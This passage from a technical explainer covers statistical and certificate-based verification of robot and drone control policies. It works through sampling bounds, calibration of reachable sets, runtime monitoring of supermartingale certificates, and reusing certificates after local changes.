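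Li and colleagues suggest certifying a larger region in advance by covering it with balls. This works for two-dimensional slices, like the ones they plot, but not for all twelve dimensions of the drone race. A twelve-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², so covering a cube with sides of length 1 would take at least 750 billion of them.

### Confidence from sampled runs

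The number of runs needed to check a policy by sampling does not grow with the number of state variables. An engineer first chooses a policy and a set of accepted starts, then draws n starts at random from the set and runs the policy from each. If more than a share ε of the set would fail, the probability that all n runs succeed is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 230 successes in a row, the engineer can be 90% confident that at most 1% of the accepted starts fail. For 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% fail, 6,905 successes in a row are enough.

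The result is weaker than a proof in two ways. It doesn't identify the starting states that fail, which may all lie in one region of the set. It also requires fixing the policy and the threshold before the test, since someone who keeps adjusting the threshold until the runs succeed may have been lucky.

In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (March 2026), Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues try to allow such adjustments. Their method corrects a learned reach-avoid set by simulating the policy from a few chosen states. It starts with a set D of randomly drawn states whose outcomes are unknown, and repeatedly picks the one where the current estimate h is most likely to be wrong. It simulates the policy from there for 30 steps, adds the result to a set Q, and refits h. It uses a separate random set C, whose outcomes are known, to calibrate its guess about where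 h is wrong.

Let e(z) be 1 if the final h gives the wrong sign for a new random state z, and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that

P_{C,D}[ P_z(e(z) ≥ ω | C, D) ≤ ε̄(|Q|, δ) + α + ε_α ] ≥ 1 − β − δ.

The inner probability is the share of states that h misclassifies, and the outer probability is the confidence over the random draws of C and D. The threshold ω is 0.3, so e(z) ≥ ω means a wrong sign. The term ε̄ grows with the number of states in Q. The terms α and ε_α measure how well C calibrates the guesses.

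Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method on slices of Li and colleagues' drone race, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001. For two-dimensional slices, the theorem gives at least 89.99% confidence that h misclassifies at most about 10% of states. The bound rises to about 17% in three dimensions and 21% in four. Most of the bound comes from α + ε_α, which is 8%, 15% and 20% in the three cases. Simulating more states can't reduce it below these figures.

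Two earlier methods by Lin and Bansal gave tighter bounds, between 0.3% and 5% in their best settings, though the tightest needed the most simulations. Their bounds limit the share of accepted states that fail, while the bound from Deglurkar and colleagues limits the share of the whole slice that is wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected. If the accepted set covers a fifth of the slice, a 10% error over the slice allows half of the accepted states to fail. The new method gives a more accurate boundary for the number of simulations it uses, but its theorem bounds the risk of starting from an accepted state less tightly.

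The proof also relies on C being independent of h, but the experiments use the same C in every round. Deglurkar and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak because h is fitted only to states from D. But C influences which of those states the method picks and when the method stops, so the method can end up with an h that does well on C by chance. Drawing a new C in each round would remove this dependence but require about 100 more simulations each time.

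The stopping rule may not measure learning well either. The method stops when its estimate of the error is below 0.3 in every remaining state. Deglurkar and colleagues multiply the underlying score by 0.95 in each round so that the estimate can fall this low. Once h makes few mistakes on C, the estimate is twice this score, and it then takes about 37 rounds to fall from 2 to 0.3, whichever states the method has picked. This would explain why picking states at random took about as many simulations as picking them near the boundary, which they call seemingly counterintuitive. Picking them near the boundary did produce more accurate sets.

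### When the real system differs from the model

These checks use a model, except for sampled runs on the real robot. A certificate can tolerate a small error in the model. If the real next state is never more than a distance q from the predicted one, V is at most L_V·q higher at the real state than at the predicted one, so a certified decrease of ε becomes a decrease of at least ε − L_V·q. The grid example, with ε = 0.01 and L_V = 1, tolerates errors of up to 0.01 units per step.

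Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft certificate tolerates almost no model error. If its slope is 1 per metre, a decrease of 10⁻⁷ allows a position error of a tenth of a micrometre per step. Their model of orbital motion is a linear approximation, so the real error could easily be larger. Even the decrease of 10⁻⁴ that they targeted in training, but did not verify, would allow only a tenth of a millimetre.

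*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) proposes monitoring the certificate while the system operates. In a deterministic system, a single step on which V doesn't fall enough is a violation, but in a random system V may rise on any step by chance, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

The monitor tests the certificate by betting against it. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of that wealth on each step. The wealth grows when V falls by less than the average decrease the certificate requires, and shrinks when V falls by more. If the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By the maximal inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. If the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20, the chance of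 a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the system runs.

In the sticky corridor, the model has the agent move with probability one half, so the cell number should fall by 0.5 per step on average. The monitor bets half its wealth on each step, which multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when the agent sticks and by 0.5 when it moves. If the floor is stickier than the model and the agent moves only a quarter of the time, wealth typically grows by 14% per step and reaches 20 after about 23 steps. The agent needs 28 steps on average to get home from cell 7, so the alarm may come only near the end of the run, even though the agent moves at half the certified speed.

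Small violations take far longer to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, which depends on the average score per step, scaled so that no score is below −1. For an average score of 0.01, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of an alarm within about 479,000 observations, if the monitor's wealth is 1 when the violation begins. That is 2,400 of Du and colleagues' longest flights. The actual delay can be much shorter, as the experiments show:

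| Change in the system | Runs with an alarm, out of 50 | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Building with 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building with 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks with burst probability 0.35 | 0 | none |
| Tanks with burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller weakened by 5% | 16 | most runs had no alarm |
| Linear controller weakened by 20% | 50 | 2,264 |

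These results are for a monitor that sets its stake according to earlier scores in nearby states. Monitors that weighted all earlier scores equally, or favoured recent ones, never detected the changes in the building or the tanks. In those systems, the certificate failed only in some regions, and good steps elsewhere outweighed the bad ones. In tests of only whether V rises on average, on changed versions of systems with LogRASM certificates, the monitor that used nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%.

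The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate holds. The monitor also checks only the states that the system visits, and an alarm may come too late to prevent a crash. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the choice of a safe response to future work.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes an operator knows where the system has changed but not how, for example after a spill on a warehouse floor. Checking the certificate again would require a new model of that area. Lutz and colleagues show that a reach-avoid supermartingale still gives a guarantee without one. Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed area. If m is at least 1, the new guaranteed probability of success is

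p′ = min(p, 1 − 1/m).

Any visit to the changed area is counted as a failure. V starts at 1 or below and has to reach m before the system can enter that area. Wherever V is below m, the dynamics are unchanged and the decrease condition still holds, so V reaches m with probability at most 1/m. The same certificate can't give a better guarantee, because the system might stop moving altogether in the changed area, and then V couldn't fall. If m is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee.

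In the corridor where the agent moves left with probability 0.8, V = 2ᵏ⁻³ guaranteed a 95% chance of success from cells 0 to 3. If the floor of cell 6, where V = 8, changes in an unknown way, the guarantee drops to 87.5%. The agent's true chance of success from cell 3 is still at least 98.5%, because it has only a 1.5% chance of reaching cell 6 before the goal. If the change is in cell 2, where V = 0.5, the guarantee is lost, because an agent starting in cell 3 has to cross cell 2 to reach the goal.

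The deadline guarantee also holds, by the earlier argument that combined the risks of failure and lateness. V still falls by ε on average at each step until it reaches m, so the system succeeds within T steps with probability at least the smaller of p′ and 1 − 1/(εT).

The exact minimum of a neural certificate over an area is hard to compute, so Lutz and colleagues use a lower bound, which can only make the new guarantee more cautious. They report that this takes about a thousandth of the computation of a full recertification. In their example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a guaranteed success probability of 0.88. When a third room becomes unsafe, the guarantee drops to 0.70, although the robot's normal route doesn't pass through that room.

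The robot can also use the new figure to choose another route. Suppose a trip has three such stages, each with a guarantee of 0.88, so the whole trip succeeds with probability at least 0.68. If one stage drops to 0.70, the guarantee for the trip drops to 0.54. A detour through four unaffected stages has a guarantee of 0.60, so the robot should take the detour to maximize the guaranteed probability of arriving safely, even though the trip will take longer.
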